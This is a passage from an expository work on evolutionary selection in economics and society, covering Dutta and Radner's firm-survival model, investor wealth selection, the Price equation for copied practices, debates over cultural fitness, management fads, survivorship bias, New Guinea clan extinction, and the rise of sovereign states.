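*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) derives a stronger result from a similar lack of margin. It models a firm with a reserve of capital. The firm's earnings average m a year, with variance s, and random losses can reduce the reserve as easily as good years can increase it. The owner may pay out any part of the reserve at any time. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails permanently.

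They first have to say what profit means here. If it meant the present value of earnings, the best policy would be never to pay anything out, because this keeps the firm earning for as long as possible. Investors would then never receive a return. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of all payouts, discounted at the interest rate r:

Profit = E ∫ e^(−rt) dW(t)

W(t) is the total the firm has paid out by time t, and the integral runs from the firm's founding to its failure.

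Let V(y) be the highest profit an owner can expect when the reserve is y. A dollar paid out is worth a dollar, while a dollar kept in the firm adds V′(y), the slope of V at y. When the reserve is small, an extra dollar may save the firm, so V′(y) is greater than 1 and the owner should keep it. This protection is worth less as the reserve grows, and at some level b* the slope falls to 1. The best policy is therefore to pay out nothing while the reserve is below b* and to pay out any excess over b* immediately.

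This policy makes failure certain. The reserve never rises above b*, and whenever it is at b*, a run of losses has some chance of wiping it out before it returns. The firm faces this risk repeatedly, so such a run eventually occurs. Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time until failure is finite.

Now take an owner who pays out a fixed amount w each year, where w is less than average earnings. The reserve tends to grow without limit, so ruin becomes less likely each year the firm survives. The chance that the firm never fails is:

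P = 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

In an example with invented figures, a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 10%. Solving the model gives a reserve of b* = $5.74 million. The table compares the best policy with two fixed payouts, all starting from that reserve.

| Policy | Present value of payouts | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
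| Pay out everything above $5.74 million | $10.0 million | 0% |
| Pay out $0.8 million a year | $6.4 million | 44% |
| Pay out $0.5 million a year | $4.4 million | 76% |

The first firm lasts 27.5 years on average. The other two can last forever, but only because they keep money that their owners could have spent. If we measure fitness by survival, the three firms rank in the reverse order of their profits.

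The profit-maximizing owner's firm is doomed because the owner won't let its reserve grow past b*, not because the owner is reckless. When Dutta and Radner let owners choose how much risk to take, a maximizer near bankruptcy acts as if survival were the only goal and picks the project with the highest average earnings relative to their variance. Near b*, the maximizer picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the risk. The limit on the reserve depends on the assumption of decreasing returns, which means that extra capital eventually earns less than the interest rate. An owner who could always reinvest at more than the interest rate would have no reason to stop at b*.

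### Would anyone finance the survivors?

Friedman's defenders could answer that investors want the highest return, so they might fund only firms that maximize payouts, and the long-lived firms would never open. In the table, a dollar invested in the first firm produces payouts worth $1.74, compared with $1.11 for a firm that pays $0.8 million a year and $0.77 for one that pays $0.5 million.

Dutta and Radner reply that a firm has to offer investors only the return the market requires. If investors can get $1.10 for each dollar elsewhere, the second firm in the table can raise money even though it falls far short of the maximum, but the third firm can't. Good projects therefore give their owners some freedom, which they can use to build up a reserve. In Dutta and Radner's example, the entrepreneur pays investors the return they require but draws no income, and leaves the difference in the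 firm until the date when a maximizer would have gone bankrupt. Investors lose nothing, since the entrepreneur bears the whole cost.

This freedom disappears if anyone can instantly copy the best project in unlimited numbers. Competition for funds then raises the required return to the highest that any firm can offer, and every firm that gets funded has to maximize profit. Dutta and Radner think this case is unrealistic because copying takes time.

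They also show that the hypothesis fails even with a steady supply of new firms. Maximizers keep entering and failing, so their number levels off. The firms that never fail accumulate without limit and eventually make up nearly all of the population.

"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose 90 firms like the first in the table and 10 like the second open each year. The number of maximizers settles at about 90 × 27.5, or 2,475. The number of firms that will never fail grows by about 4.4 a year, so they take more than five centuries to catch up. If the two kinds opened in equal numbers, catching up would take fifty or sixty years. No industry keeps the same technology and interest rate for five hundred years, so the theorem is better as a refutation of Friedman's inference than as a forecast of real industries.

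Dutta and Radner discuss two more ways in which real firms differ from those in the model. A failing firm can often raise new money, and it will survive if it does so after every crisis. But Dutta and Radner expect each rescue to cost more than the last, until closing is the better choice. A firm with a large reserve may also attract a takeover by someone who wants to pay the money out. If takeovers are expensive, this threat limits the reserve but doesn't eliminate it.

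### Investors and their share of wealth

The market selection hypothesis also has a version for investors, which holds that those with accurate beliefs end up with the money. Fitness here is an investor's long-run share of total wealth. A repeated bet shows how this works.

A biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, every investor divides all her wealth between heads and tails, and those who backed the winning side share the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. Ann puts a fraction a of her wealth on heads and Bob puts a fraction b. Heads then multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by a/b, and tails multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The average growth of the logarithm of that ratio is:

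G = 0.6 × ln(a/b) + 0.4 × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Ann maximizes G by setting a to 0.6, the true probability of heads, whatever Bob does. Suppose she does this, while Bob believes the probability is 70% and stakes 70% of his wealth on heads. G is then 0.0226, so her wealth grows by about 2.3% per toss relative to his. If they start with equal wealth and the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, Ann finishes with 91% of their combined wealth.

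Different spending habits can reverse this result. If Ann spends 5% of her wealth before each toss and Bob spends 2%, she loses about 3.1% per toss relative to him, which is more than she gains from her better judgement. After the same 100 tosses, she has 30% of their combined wealth.

Attitudes to risk can matter even more. Carl knows the odds as well as Ann does, but he cares only about his average winnings. If half of the pot is on heads, a dollar staked on heads returns $1.20 on average and a dollar staked on tails returns 80 cents. Carl therefore always puts everything on heads, and the first tails ruins him. He has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten tosses. Ann's bets return only $1.04 per dollar on average, but she never loses more than a fifth of her wealth on one toss. Average offspring number failed as a definition of fitness for the same reason, since wealth multiplies from one round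 to the next just as offspring do.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed markets of this type in 1992, with savings rates fixed in advance. When everyone saves at the same rate, wealth flows to the investors whose stakes are closest to the true odds. An investor who knows the odds but bets too boldly or too cautiously can therefore lose to one whose beliefs are mistaken but whose stakes are closer to those odds.

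In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni found more support for the hypothesis in a model where investors choose how much to save. If they are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible outcome, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. Unlike Carl, investors in this model never gamble everything, because they would do almost anything to avoid having nothing. But if some are more patient than others, a more patient investor with worse forecasts can still win, as Bob did.

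### Evidence on profit, survival and growth

To find out whether profit decides which firms survive, researchers have to separate profit from efficiency. Suppose two ice plants use the same inputs. One makes 100 tons and sells them for $10 a ton, while the other makes 80 tons and sells them for $14 a ton because it is closer to its customers. The first is physically more efficient, but the second has revenue of $1,120, compared with $1,000 for the first. Researchers who record only revenue will describe the second plant as more productive.

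Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson avoided this problem in a 2008 study of American factories. They used the five manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 and chose 11 fairly uniform products, including ice, concrete and white bread, for which the census recorded physical quantities as well as sales. Plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, with a correlation of about −0.5. Plants were more likely to close if their physical productivity was low or if demand for their output was weak. Demand had the larger effect, so an inefficient plant with strong demand could outlast an efficient one with weak demand.

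These results support Alchian's claim that a firm's survival depends on what it earns, regardless of how it earns it. They don't show that the surviving plants came close to the highest profit they could have made. They also undermine any argument that infers a firm's technical efficiency directly from its survival.

Profit seems to be a much weaker guide to growth. In a 2007 study of French manufacturing, Alex Coad found that firms with higher profit rates later grew faster, but the relationship was so small that he suggested treating profit and growth as independent. Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues concluded something similar in the 2010 study of French and Italian industry mentioned in the previous section.

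Profit may matter more to young firms, which find it harder to borrow. In a 2013 study of new Swedish firms in knowledge-intensive industries, Frédéric Delmar, Alexander McKelvie and Karl Wennberg found that profitability improved both survival and growth, while growth improved profitability but made survival less likely. A young firm that had grown quickly was therefore fitter if fitness is measured by growth, but less fit if it is measured by survival.

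### Cause, measure or goal

Profit is most useful in explaining selection when it is treated as a cause of fitness. It can pay for a reserve that prevents failure, or for new branches that take customers from rivals. Its effect depends on how the firm uses the money, as the earlier comparison of two firms with different reinvestment rates showed. When tested, the claim that profitable firms last longer has held up better than the claim that they grow faster.

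Using profit as the measure of fitness itself is harder to defend. Anyone explaining a change by selection has to specify what becomes more common, and a dollar the owner takes home doesn't make the firm or its methods more common. A further rule is needed to connect profit with survival, market share or imitation, so it is simpler to use one of those as the measure and treat profit as one of its causes.

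Profit can also be the owner's goal, but the firms that earn the most don't necessarily survive competition. In the table above, the owner who gets $10 million from a firm that fails after 27.5 years has done better than the owner who gets $4.4 million from a firm that may last forever. Other owners accept low profits because they enjoy the work. Therefore, a historian who finds mostly cautious, cash-rich firms in an old industry can't conclude that caution made their owners rich.

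## Does a practice become fitter when others copy it?

Firm C, in the three-firm example, earned the best margin in its market and then closed because its owner retired. Both rivals had already adopted its method of scheduling work, so the method took over the industry even though the firm disappeared. A historian could correctly report either outcome, depending on whether they assign fitness to the firm or to the practice.

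### Firm C's method in the Price equation

Let z be 1 for a firm that uses the method and 0 for a firm that doesn't, and weight each firm by its market share as before. Only C uses the method at the start, so the average is 0.3. At the end A and B both use it and hold the whole market, so the average is 1.0. The relative fitnesses of A, B and C are still 0.8, 3.0 and 0, and the two terms of the equation are:

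Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 3.0 × 0) + (0.3 × 0 × 1) − 0.3 = −0.3

E(w × Δz) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 3.0 × 1) = 1.0

Selection among the firms removed the method's only user, so the method would have disappeared if no other firm had copied it. Copying by the two survivors added 1.0 to the method's weighted frequency, for a net rise of 0.7.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, call the second term a transmission effect, or in social populations an "exploration or innovation effect". On that reading, the method spread despite selection. But this depends on treating firms as the members of the population. If the members are scheduling methods instead, C's method goes from 30% of the market to 100%, a relative fitness of 3.33, and the methods that A and B used before fall from 70% to zero. No method changes, so the covariance term accounts for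 the whole rise.

| Members of the population | Selection | Change within members | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Scheduling methods | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 |

The two rows are equally accurate. Mistakes arise when someone uses the result for methods to draw a conclusion about firms, such as that the method must have been good for the firms that adopted it. In the example, A still earns 3% after adopting the method and B still loses 8%.

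If C had closed before anyone learned its method, the method's frequency would have fallen from 0.3 to zero. Selling the business might not have saved the method. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude from research on mergers that routines seldom survive a takeover intact, and that acquisitions tend to work better when the buyer replaces the acquired firm's culture with its own.

### Selection by removal and selection by copying

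C's exit and the spread of its method are different processes. The exit is an example of subset selection, which only removes members from a population. Hodgson and Knudsen illustrate it with a wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer in a herd, which raises the herd's average speed although no reindeer runs any faster. Bankruptcy removes firms from a population in the same way. The process stops when the variety runs out, as with the imagined biospheres discussed earlier.

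Generative selection produces new copies. It is close to what Hodgson and Knudsen's earlier paper called successor selection, but the definition now requires that copying create new variety. Members interact with their environment, some are copied more than others, and the copies are imperfect. If B has to adjust C's method to suit its night shift, the industry gains a version that nobody used before, and other firms can copy it. Because new variety keeps arriving, the process can go on indefinitely, so they expect long-lived traditions to depend on it.

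They insist that neither process implies improvement. Selection might mean that a wolverine catches the fastest reindeer or a dictator closes the most efficient firms. A researcher can't tell from a list of survivors whether something like this happened, and so also has to find out what eliminated the others.

Researchers also need to define copying. Hodgson and Knudsen require that the source helped to cause the copy, that the two are alike in the relevant respects, and that the information that makes them alike came from the source. The source doesn't have to be a template. Someone can learn to use chopsticks from a teacher, by watching another diner, or by working it out after seeing a film. But a firm that independently invents C's method hasn't copied C.

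Researchers have to judge how alike the two must be, because organizations rarely adopt a practice unchanged. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) argue that adopters alter a practice when it doesn't suit their technology, culture or internal politics. If A adopted only half of C's method, a researcher could give A a score of 0.5, and the final frequency would be 0.8. Another researcher might not count half the method as adoption, and would report 0.6.

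### The dispute over cultural fitness

In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, Gabora (2011) argues that nobody can measure the fitness of an idea objectively. Biologists count an organism's offspring in the next generation, but culture has no clear generations, because an idea that seems dead can come back when fashions change. It is also unclear what to count. The fitness of the *Mona Lisa* might be the number of prints, of people who looked at it for at least a minute, or of people who once tried to smile like her. It is also uncertain which ideas descend from which. Gabora describes a couch with letter-shaped pillows, inspired by Scrabble. The couch might descend from the game, but the game's rack, which "seats" the letters, might descend from the idea of a chair.

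She also objects more generally that people rework ideas before passing them on, whereas organisms seldom pass on changes acquired during their lives. She argues that where acquired changes accumulate, natural selection explains little, because those changes happen much faster than selection does. This is a good reason not to explain everything that happens to a practice by selection. But the Price equation already has a term for change within members, so researchers can still measure how far a practice has spread.

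Ramsey and De Block answer the problem of generations by indexing fitness to time. A researcher compares a practice's share of the population on two dates, as biologists often do for species that breed repeatedly. For the problem of what to count, Ramsey and De Block propose counting each adopter of a practice once. A designer who scans her drawing of a T-shirt and saves it on two devices hasn't made the design fitter, just as a foxglove with twice as many flowers is still one plant. Extra copies may help to win adopters, but the copies themselves don't count towards fitness. Ramsey and De Block allow other measures for special cases, such as the spread of practices between groups.

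Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson raised a harder problem in 2009. As Ramsey and De Block explain it, a practice's success depends on how readily people adopt it when they encounter it and on how long they keep it. No single number can represent both, because their relative importance depends on how many chances people have to learn.

Suppose all the firms in a trade start without a scheduling method, and each year every firm hears about one of two methods, one catchy and one durable, with equal odds. A firm without a method adopts the catchy one 80% of the time when it hears of it, and the durable one 20% of the time. Firms that already have a method ignore what they hear. Half the users of the catchy method give it up each year and start looking again the next year, while nobody gives up the durable one. After one year, 40% of the firms use the catchy method and 10% use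 the durable one. The durable method takes the lead in the seventh year, and after ten years 45% of the firms use it and 26% use the catchy one.

Strimling and his colleagues argued that fitness values can contradict each other. Practice 1 may reach a stable balance with practice 2 and, separately, with practice 3, which they took to mean that all three are equally fit. Yet practice 3 may drive out practice 2 when only those two compete. They therefore concluded that talk of cultural fitness can be meaningless when people have few chances to learn.

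Ramsey and De Block reply that the same puzzle arises in forests. Douglas fir grows quickly in sunny gaps but not in deep shade, so in a forest with occasional fires and fallen trees it might coexist with hemlock, or with spruce. Yet hemlock and spruce might not coexist with each other. Biologists still consider fitness meaningful, but they conclude that fitness values apply only among a given set of competitors under given conditions.

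Tim Lewens suggested in 2012 that theorists might do better without the concept of cultural fitness. In his view, the leading theories mainly add up what many individuals learn, and selection is not central to them. Ramsey and De Block accept that a theory that doesn't need selection would have little need for fitness, but they argue that these theories would explain much less without selection. Lewens also argues, in *Cultural selection*, that the Price approach has to separate how many descendants a member has from how closely they resemble it, and that the two are hard to separate in culture. If A adopts a heavily altered version of C's method, we can say either that the method gained a descendant that resembles it poorly or that it gained no descendant. The choice moves part of the change from one term of the Price equation to the other.

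### Which replies carry over to organizations

Indexing fitness to time works at least as well for firms as for people, since business records are usually dated. But the researcher has to state the dates, because one of the two scheduling methods would be ahead after one year and the other after ten.

Counting each adopter once works less well for firms than for people, because firms differ much more in size. If nine small firms with a tenth of the market between them use a practice and one giant does not, the practice's frequency is 90% by firms and 10% by sales. A study of how managers make decisions should probably count firms, while a study of how most of the work gets done should weight them by size. Mergers can also distort the count. If one of two firms using a practice bought the other, the number of firms using it would fall from two to one, although nobody had stopped using it.

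Ramsey and De Block count something as culture only if it has a lasting effect on behaviour. This part of their proposal is more useful for organizations than for T-shirts. By that standard, a company that praises a new management system in its annual report but changes nothing else hasn't adopted it, so surveys that ask managers whether they "use" a system will overstate its spread.

The forest reply also applies to culture, but it shows only that the concept of fitness is no more confused there than in biology. If fitness values hold only among a given set of competitors, researchers need a new estimate each time a new practice appears, and they already have little data when they study a few firms in a changing market.

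Gabora's objection still has some force on ancestry, which is not among the four problems that Ramsey and De Block set out to answer. Licences, franchise manuals and consultants' contracts can show who learned from whom. Without such records, a researcher can say how common a practice became but not how much of the increase came from copying.

### Copying for approval

Being copied isn't a reliable sign of merit, because firms don't copy only what works. Still, copying can preserve useful practices that the people who follow them can't explain. Writers on cultural evolution often cite the Tukanoan people of Amazonia, who make poisonous manioc root safe to eat by a method that includes waiting two days before baking the bread. Lewens argues that blind imitation can't explain how such a method began. Someone had to notice what worked, and a general liking for fermented food probably helped.

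The best-known argument that organizations copy for other reasons comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), they asked why organizations in the same field become so alike, and answered that they do so without necessarily becoming more efficient. They described three sources of pressure:

- **Coercion.** Governments, parent companies and large customers require certain practices.
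- **Imitation under uncertainty.** Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that seem successful or respectable.
- **Professional norms.** Managers who trained at the same schools and belong to the same associations bring the same ideas to every employer.

In all three cases an organization may gain legitimacy, which means that people whose support it needs accept it as proper. One example is a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. The divisions duplicated some services, and the station's executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, but they expected it to impress the companies they dealt with.

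The article was theoretical and proposed hypotheses for others to test. In a later survey of research in this tradition, Schneiberg and Clemens judge that scholars have been quite successful in showing that wider institutions influence organizations, but have had more trouble identifying the mechanism. This makes it hard to tell whether the practices firms copy are the better ones, because a practice's spread will look much the same on a chart whether firms adopt it to cut costs, to satisfy a regulator or to look modern.

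Copying a practice for approval can be sensible. If banks lend only to firms with a certain certificate, having it helps a firm survive even if it doesn't improve the firm's work. Staw and Epstein (2000) studied large American companies associated with popular techniques such as total quality management, a system for involving all staff in improving quality. These companies did not perform better economically, but outsiders admired them more and rated their management more highly, and their chief executives earned more. The techniques may therefore have benefited the people who introduced them more than the shareholders.

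### Management fads

Approval more easily explains why a practice spreads than why firms later drop it. Staw and Epstein note that business writers usually praise current techniques by pointing to the prestigious companies that use them, and agree that older techniques never deserved their popularity. Abrahamson's *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991) questioned the then dominant view that innovations spread because they benefit their adopters. He argued that the processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with others that spread inefficient ones.

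Strang and Macy's *In search of excellence* (2001) presents a computer model of what it calls adaptive emulation, in which firms that think they are failing imitate their most successful peers. Each manager follows a sensible rule, and nobody copies for the sake of appearances. Yet the simulations produced waves of adoption even when the innovation was worthless. Cycles of adoption and abandonment appeared most reliably when the innovation had a small positive effect.

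A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 firms have results that depend only on luck, and each year the worst 50 copy whatever the best firm does. One firm tries a worthless practice and happens to come top, so 50 others adopt it. The next year, the chance that the best firm is one of the 51 users is 51%. If it is, about 25 more firms adopt the practice, bringing the total to about 76. If it isn't, about half of the users are among the worst 50 and drop the practice to copy the new leader, which leaves about 25 users. Whether the practice spreads to three quarters of the industry or starts to disappear therefore depends only on luck.

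Real managers look at a firm's prestige as well as its results. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) studied reports from managers on benchmarking teams, which look at other companies' methods to improve their own company's. The reports supported much of the model, because the teams started from a problem, concentrated on performance and relied heavily on success stories. But the managers also paid close attention to prestigious firms, so Strang and Still revised the model to let firms imitate a corporate elite. The managers were describing their own work, and may have overstated how much they focused on performance.

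### Learning only from survivors

Even a manager who ignores prestige and studies many firms can be misled, because the firms available to study are those that haven't failed. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed that this can make risky practices look profitable even when they have no effect on average performance. Books and the business press make the problem worse by concentrating on successful companies.

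The effect can be strong enough to make a harmful practice look good. In a hypothetical industry, 500 cautious firms each earn 5% on their capital, and another 500 borrow heavily to expand. Half of the borrowers earn 24%, and the other half lose 20% and close. The borrowers average 2%, less than the cautious firms, but anyone who studies only the 750 firms still trading will see borrowers earning 24%.

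If the cautious firms act on this, all 750 will borrow heavily and half will close the next year, leaving 375. Without copying, 625 would be left. Heavy borrowing goes from 50% of the firms to 33% after the first closures, then to 100% once the others imitate it. As with firm C's method, selection among firms made the practice rarer and copying made it universal. Here, though, managers copied the practice because the closures had hidden how risky it was.

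Researchers can correct this error by including firms that closed, but they can still misinterpret the data. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell observed that people call the same decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turns out. He accepted that better samples alone won't reveal what makes firms succeed, since many things affect a firm's results and some of them are random. Useless habits can also spread along with useful ones. A company that copies everything about a successful rival will copy its dress code as well as its stock control. Gabora calls this hitchhiking, a term from genetics for genes that spread because they sit close to a beneficial one.

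Firms can still benefit from learning from each other. Park and Puranam used computer models in *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials* to show that learning from others can help even when the others know no more than the learner, because it corrects some weaknesses of learning from one's own experience. For example, a manager who tries a good method once and has bad luck may never try it again unless she sees it working elsewhere.

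### How a practice can spread while harming its users

A practice can keep spreading even if it makes every firm that uses it more likely to close. Let p be the share of firms that use the practice and d the amount it adds to their yearly closure rate. Let c be the rate at which each user wins over other firms when almost no firms use the practice yet. As the practice spreads, fewer firms are left to persuade, so this rate falls to c(1 − p).

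Leaving aside closures that affect all firms equally, the number of users grows at the rate c(1 − p) − d, and the number of non-users shrinks at the rate cp. The gap between the two growth rates is c − d. By the same algebra that produced the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(c − d)

The practice therefore spreads whenever c is larger than d. Suppose users close at a rate of 15% a year and other firms at 10%, so d is 0.05, and suppose c is 0.2. If new firms choose practices in the existing proportions, a practice used by 10% of firms at the start is used by 69% after twenty years. Over the same period, the industry's average closure rate rises from 10.5% to about 13.5%. The practice is therefore unfit throughout if fitness is measured by firms' survival, but fit if it is measured by the number of adopters. Lewontin's mutant particles also spread while harming their host, crowding out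 normal particles inside a mould and then killing it.

Firms may notice the harm and give the practice up. If users abandon it at the yearly rate a, we subtract ap from the right-hand side, and the practice no longer takes over completely. Its share settles at 1 − a/(c − d), which is 67% if a is 5% a year. It disappears only if a is at least c − d, which is 15% a year here. Approval, fads, missing records of failure and any delay between a practice's benefits and its harm can all raise c or lower a.

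In this model, firms that use the practice do worse than firms that don't. A practice can also help each firm against its rivals and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two shops each earn 100 a week. Staying open late costs a shop 10 but takes 20 of profit from a rival that closes early, so the first shop to try it earns 110 and the other earns 80. If the second shop copies the first, both pay for the extra hours, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 90. Copying still raises the second shop's earnings from 80 to 90, and either shop would earn only 80 if it alone went back to its old hours.

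## What counts as success for an institution or a technology?

The two shops at the end of the previous section have weekly earnings, so it's easy to see how late opening affected each one. A marriage custom, a constitution or a keyboard layout has no earnings of its own. People gain or lose by using it, but in different amounts and often not in money, so we can't measure its success by profit.

The death of an institution or a technology is also harder to date. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern European trading towns, held its last general assembly in 1669. Nobody formally dissolved it, and three of the towns jointly owned its old London trading post until selling it in the 1850s. A technology can disappear from one use but survive in another. Computer makers stopped using vacuum tubes around 1960, but guitarists still buy amplifiers that contain them.

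It is also hard to know what an institution has to be good at. A biologist studying animal behaviour can start from a short list of tasks, such as finding food, avoiding predators and mating. Bagg argues in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* that social practices face too many pressures for such a list, though he singles out the market as unusually well understood. He also distinguishes practices that spread by increasing the number of people in a group from those that succeed in any other way. Clan warfare in New Guinea is a good first example because a practice there can have one kind of success without the other.

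### Clans that disappear

A custom that helps the group that follows it, for instance by making its members more loyal in war, may spread because groups without it die out. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of clans in New Guinea to test whether this could happen fast enough to matter. According to Turchin's summary of their figures in *the new guinea puzzle*, 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, disappeared per 25-year generation. Rates elsewhere on the island ran from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

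These rates can be used to estimate roughly how fast a custom spreads. Suppose a custom protects a clan completely, a fraction e of the other clans disappears each generation, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, the ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase.

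| Clans lost per generation | Years for the custom to go from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | about 6,800 |
| 16.7% (median) | about 600 |
| 18% (Mae Enga) | about 550 |
| 31.3% (highest) | about 290 |

A custom that only halved the risk would need about 1,150 years at the median rate. Soltis and his colleagues similarly concluded that a group-level trait would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Group extinction could therefore explain some slow changes in human history, but not a custom that spreads across a region within a few lifetimes.

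These figures are better read as an upper limit on the speed of selection than as evidence that it occurred. Clans could die out at the same rate for reasons unrelated to their customs, in which case no custom would gain on average. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, concede that the New Guinea records contain little information about the winners' customs.

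The rate also depends on the size of group being counted. Clans belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups and dialect groups to language groups. Turchin points out that New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which could hardly have survived if language groups often eliminated one another. Most of the fighting is between clans that speak the same language, so selection is strong on customs that differ from clan to clan and very weak on those shared by a whole language group. Turchin uses this to explain why constant warfare in New Guinea didn't produce the large states that his own theory of warfare might lead one to expect. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, no mountains or forests separated peoples, and speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages spread in turn over thousands of kilometres.

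When a defeated clan goes "extinct", most of its members survive and move in with other clans, often with relatives. Their genes survive with them, so Richerson and colleagues argue that this kind of extinction can't support much genetic selection between groups. But if the refugees adopt their hosts' customs, their own clan's customs may disappear, as a firm's routines often do after a takeover.

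The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, are a more informative case because the anthropologist Raymond Kelly identified a custom that seems to have helped the Nuer expand. In his 1985 account, which Richerson and colleagues summarize, Nuer rules about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives the bride's, helped hold together larger tribes, which could put more men into a dispute. The Nuer expanded quickly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and many Dinka lineages joined Nuer tribes. Growth is the better measure here because the Dinka still exist, so a list of extinct peoples would miss most of what happened.

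### Copying a better-off neighbour

Customs can spread much faster by imitation than by conquest. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson modelled people who imitate others who are doing well, including people in neighbouring groups. They found that a norm that benefits the whole group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions. Imitation can also combine useful norms from different places in one group.

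Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, give a version with simple payoffs. Let x be the share of a group that follows the norm. Then:

payoff without the norm = 1 + gx

payoff with the norm = 1 + gx + s(x − x̃)

The term gx is a benefit that everyone in the group receives, whether they follow the norm or not. The last term is the personal reward for following it, which is positive only if more than a share x̃ of the group already does. A norm against heavy drinking might work like this. Everyone is better off in a sober village, but a teetotaller in a village of drinkers loses company. After each round, a person meets someone, usually from the same group, and copies that person's behaviour with probability:

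½ × (1 + β × (the other person's payoff − one's own))

The number β measures how strongly people respond to a difference in success. With g = 0.3, s = 0.2 and x̃ = 0.5, people earn 1.4 in a village where everybody follows the norm and 1 in a neighbouring village where nobody does. If β = 0.5, a villager from the poorer village who meets someone from the richer one adopts the norm 60% of the time, while a villager from the richer village gives it up after such a meeting only 40% of the time.

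The first converts earn 0.9 at home while their neighbours still earn 1, so many will switch back. The norm takes hold only if people adopt it faster than they abandon it until half the village follows it, when it starts to earn more than the old custom. Ignoring chance and assuming the richer village keeps its norm, this requires just over 1% of meetings to be with the other village. The old custom would need about 1.4% to spread the other way. If the rate is 1.25% and everyone compares results with someone once a week, half of the poorer village has adopted the norm after about six years.

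In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins recounts the original model, which uses drinking as its example. Collins asks whether the process is group selection, since a norm can spread inside its new group only if individuals gain from it. As with firm C's scheduling method, the answer depends on whether the village or the norm is the bearer of fitness, because one norm has displaced another without any village dying or growing.

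There is more disagreement about how fast people learn. The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with several colleagues, built models in which culture can make cooperation harder to evolve. Boyd and colleagues reply that those models assume imitation of success is weak compared with mixing between groups. To illustrate, they simulated 500 groups of 100 people. Half the groups began with one norm and half with another, and people took 2% of their examples from outside their group. With weak imitation of success, the share of the variation that lay between groups fell from 100% to about 20%. With strong imitation, it stayed at about 80% because newcomers kept switching to their group's norm.

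This matters because groups can't copy a more successful neighbour once they are all alike. Boyd and colleagues support their assumption with studies showing that new practices, including norms, often spread completely within a generation. These studies show that people can change quickly, but not that they changed because another group was doing better. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people seem to evaluate and reshape their norms for self-interested reasons where they can, rather than simply adopting whatever their group does. For example, a chief might borrow a neighbouring group's rule because it strengthens chiefs.

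How easily outsiders can see a practice also affects whether it spreads by copying or by the failure of groups that lack it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts two possible innovations among fishing crews. Neighbours can see the antennas on a rival's boats and copy its use of radio. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it might spread only because crews without one eventually fail.

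### Why sovereign states won

The same mixture of elimination and copying appears in the history of states. Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) examines why Europe came to consist of sovereign states, each with a single final authority inside fixed borders. Growing trade in the late Middle Ages enriched towns and disrupted the feudal order, and new kinds of political organization followed. France became an early sovereign state, northern German towns formed the Hanseatic League, and Italian towns became city-states.

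Spruyt attributes the sovereign state's success more to how it handled trade and dealt with outsiders than to war. He thinks the common explanation, that war eliminated every other form, is too simple, since the state's rivals could fight too. The League defeated Denmark in 1370, and Venice remained independent until 1797. But a king could impose one currency, one set of weights and measures and one system of courts, which made business cheaper. He could also sign a treaty and make his subjects keep it. The League had no clear borders and no authority that could bind all its towns, so its promises were less reliable. Rulers preferred to deal with other sovereign rulers, and gradually excluded other kinds of organization from diplomacy. Meanwhile, towns and princes elsewhere copied sovereign institutions or left their old alliances to join a state.

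The earlier business examples didn't include selection through exclusion by rivals. A firm needs customers but doesn't usually need recognition from its competitors, whereas a state's ability to make treaties depends on whether other states accept it as a party. City-states lasted longer than the League partly because they looked enough like sovereign states to outsiders.

Spruyt's explanation is plausible without the word "fitness", as Bagg would expect. He argues that once researchers have good evidence for a selection hypothesis about society, the hypothesis will mostly repeat an explanation that historians had already considered in ordinary terms. The vocabulary still helps to separate the question Spruyt answers, why one form of organization became universal, from the question of which individual states will last.

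### Weak states that survive

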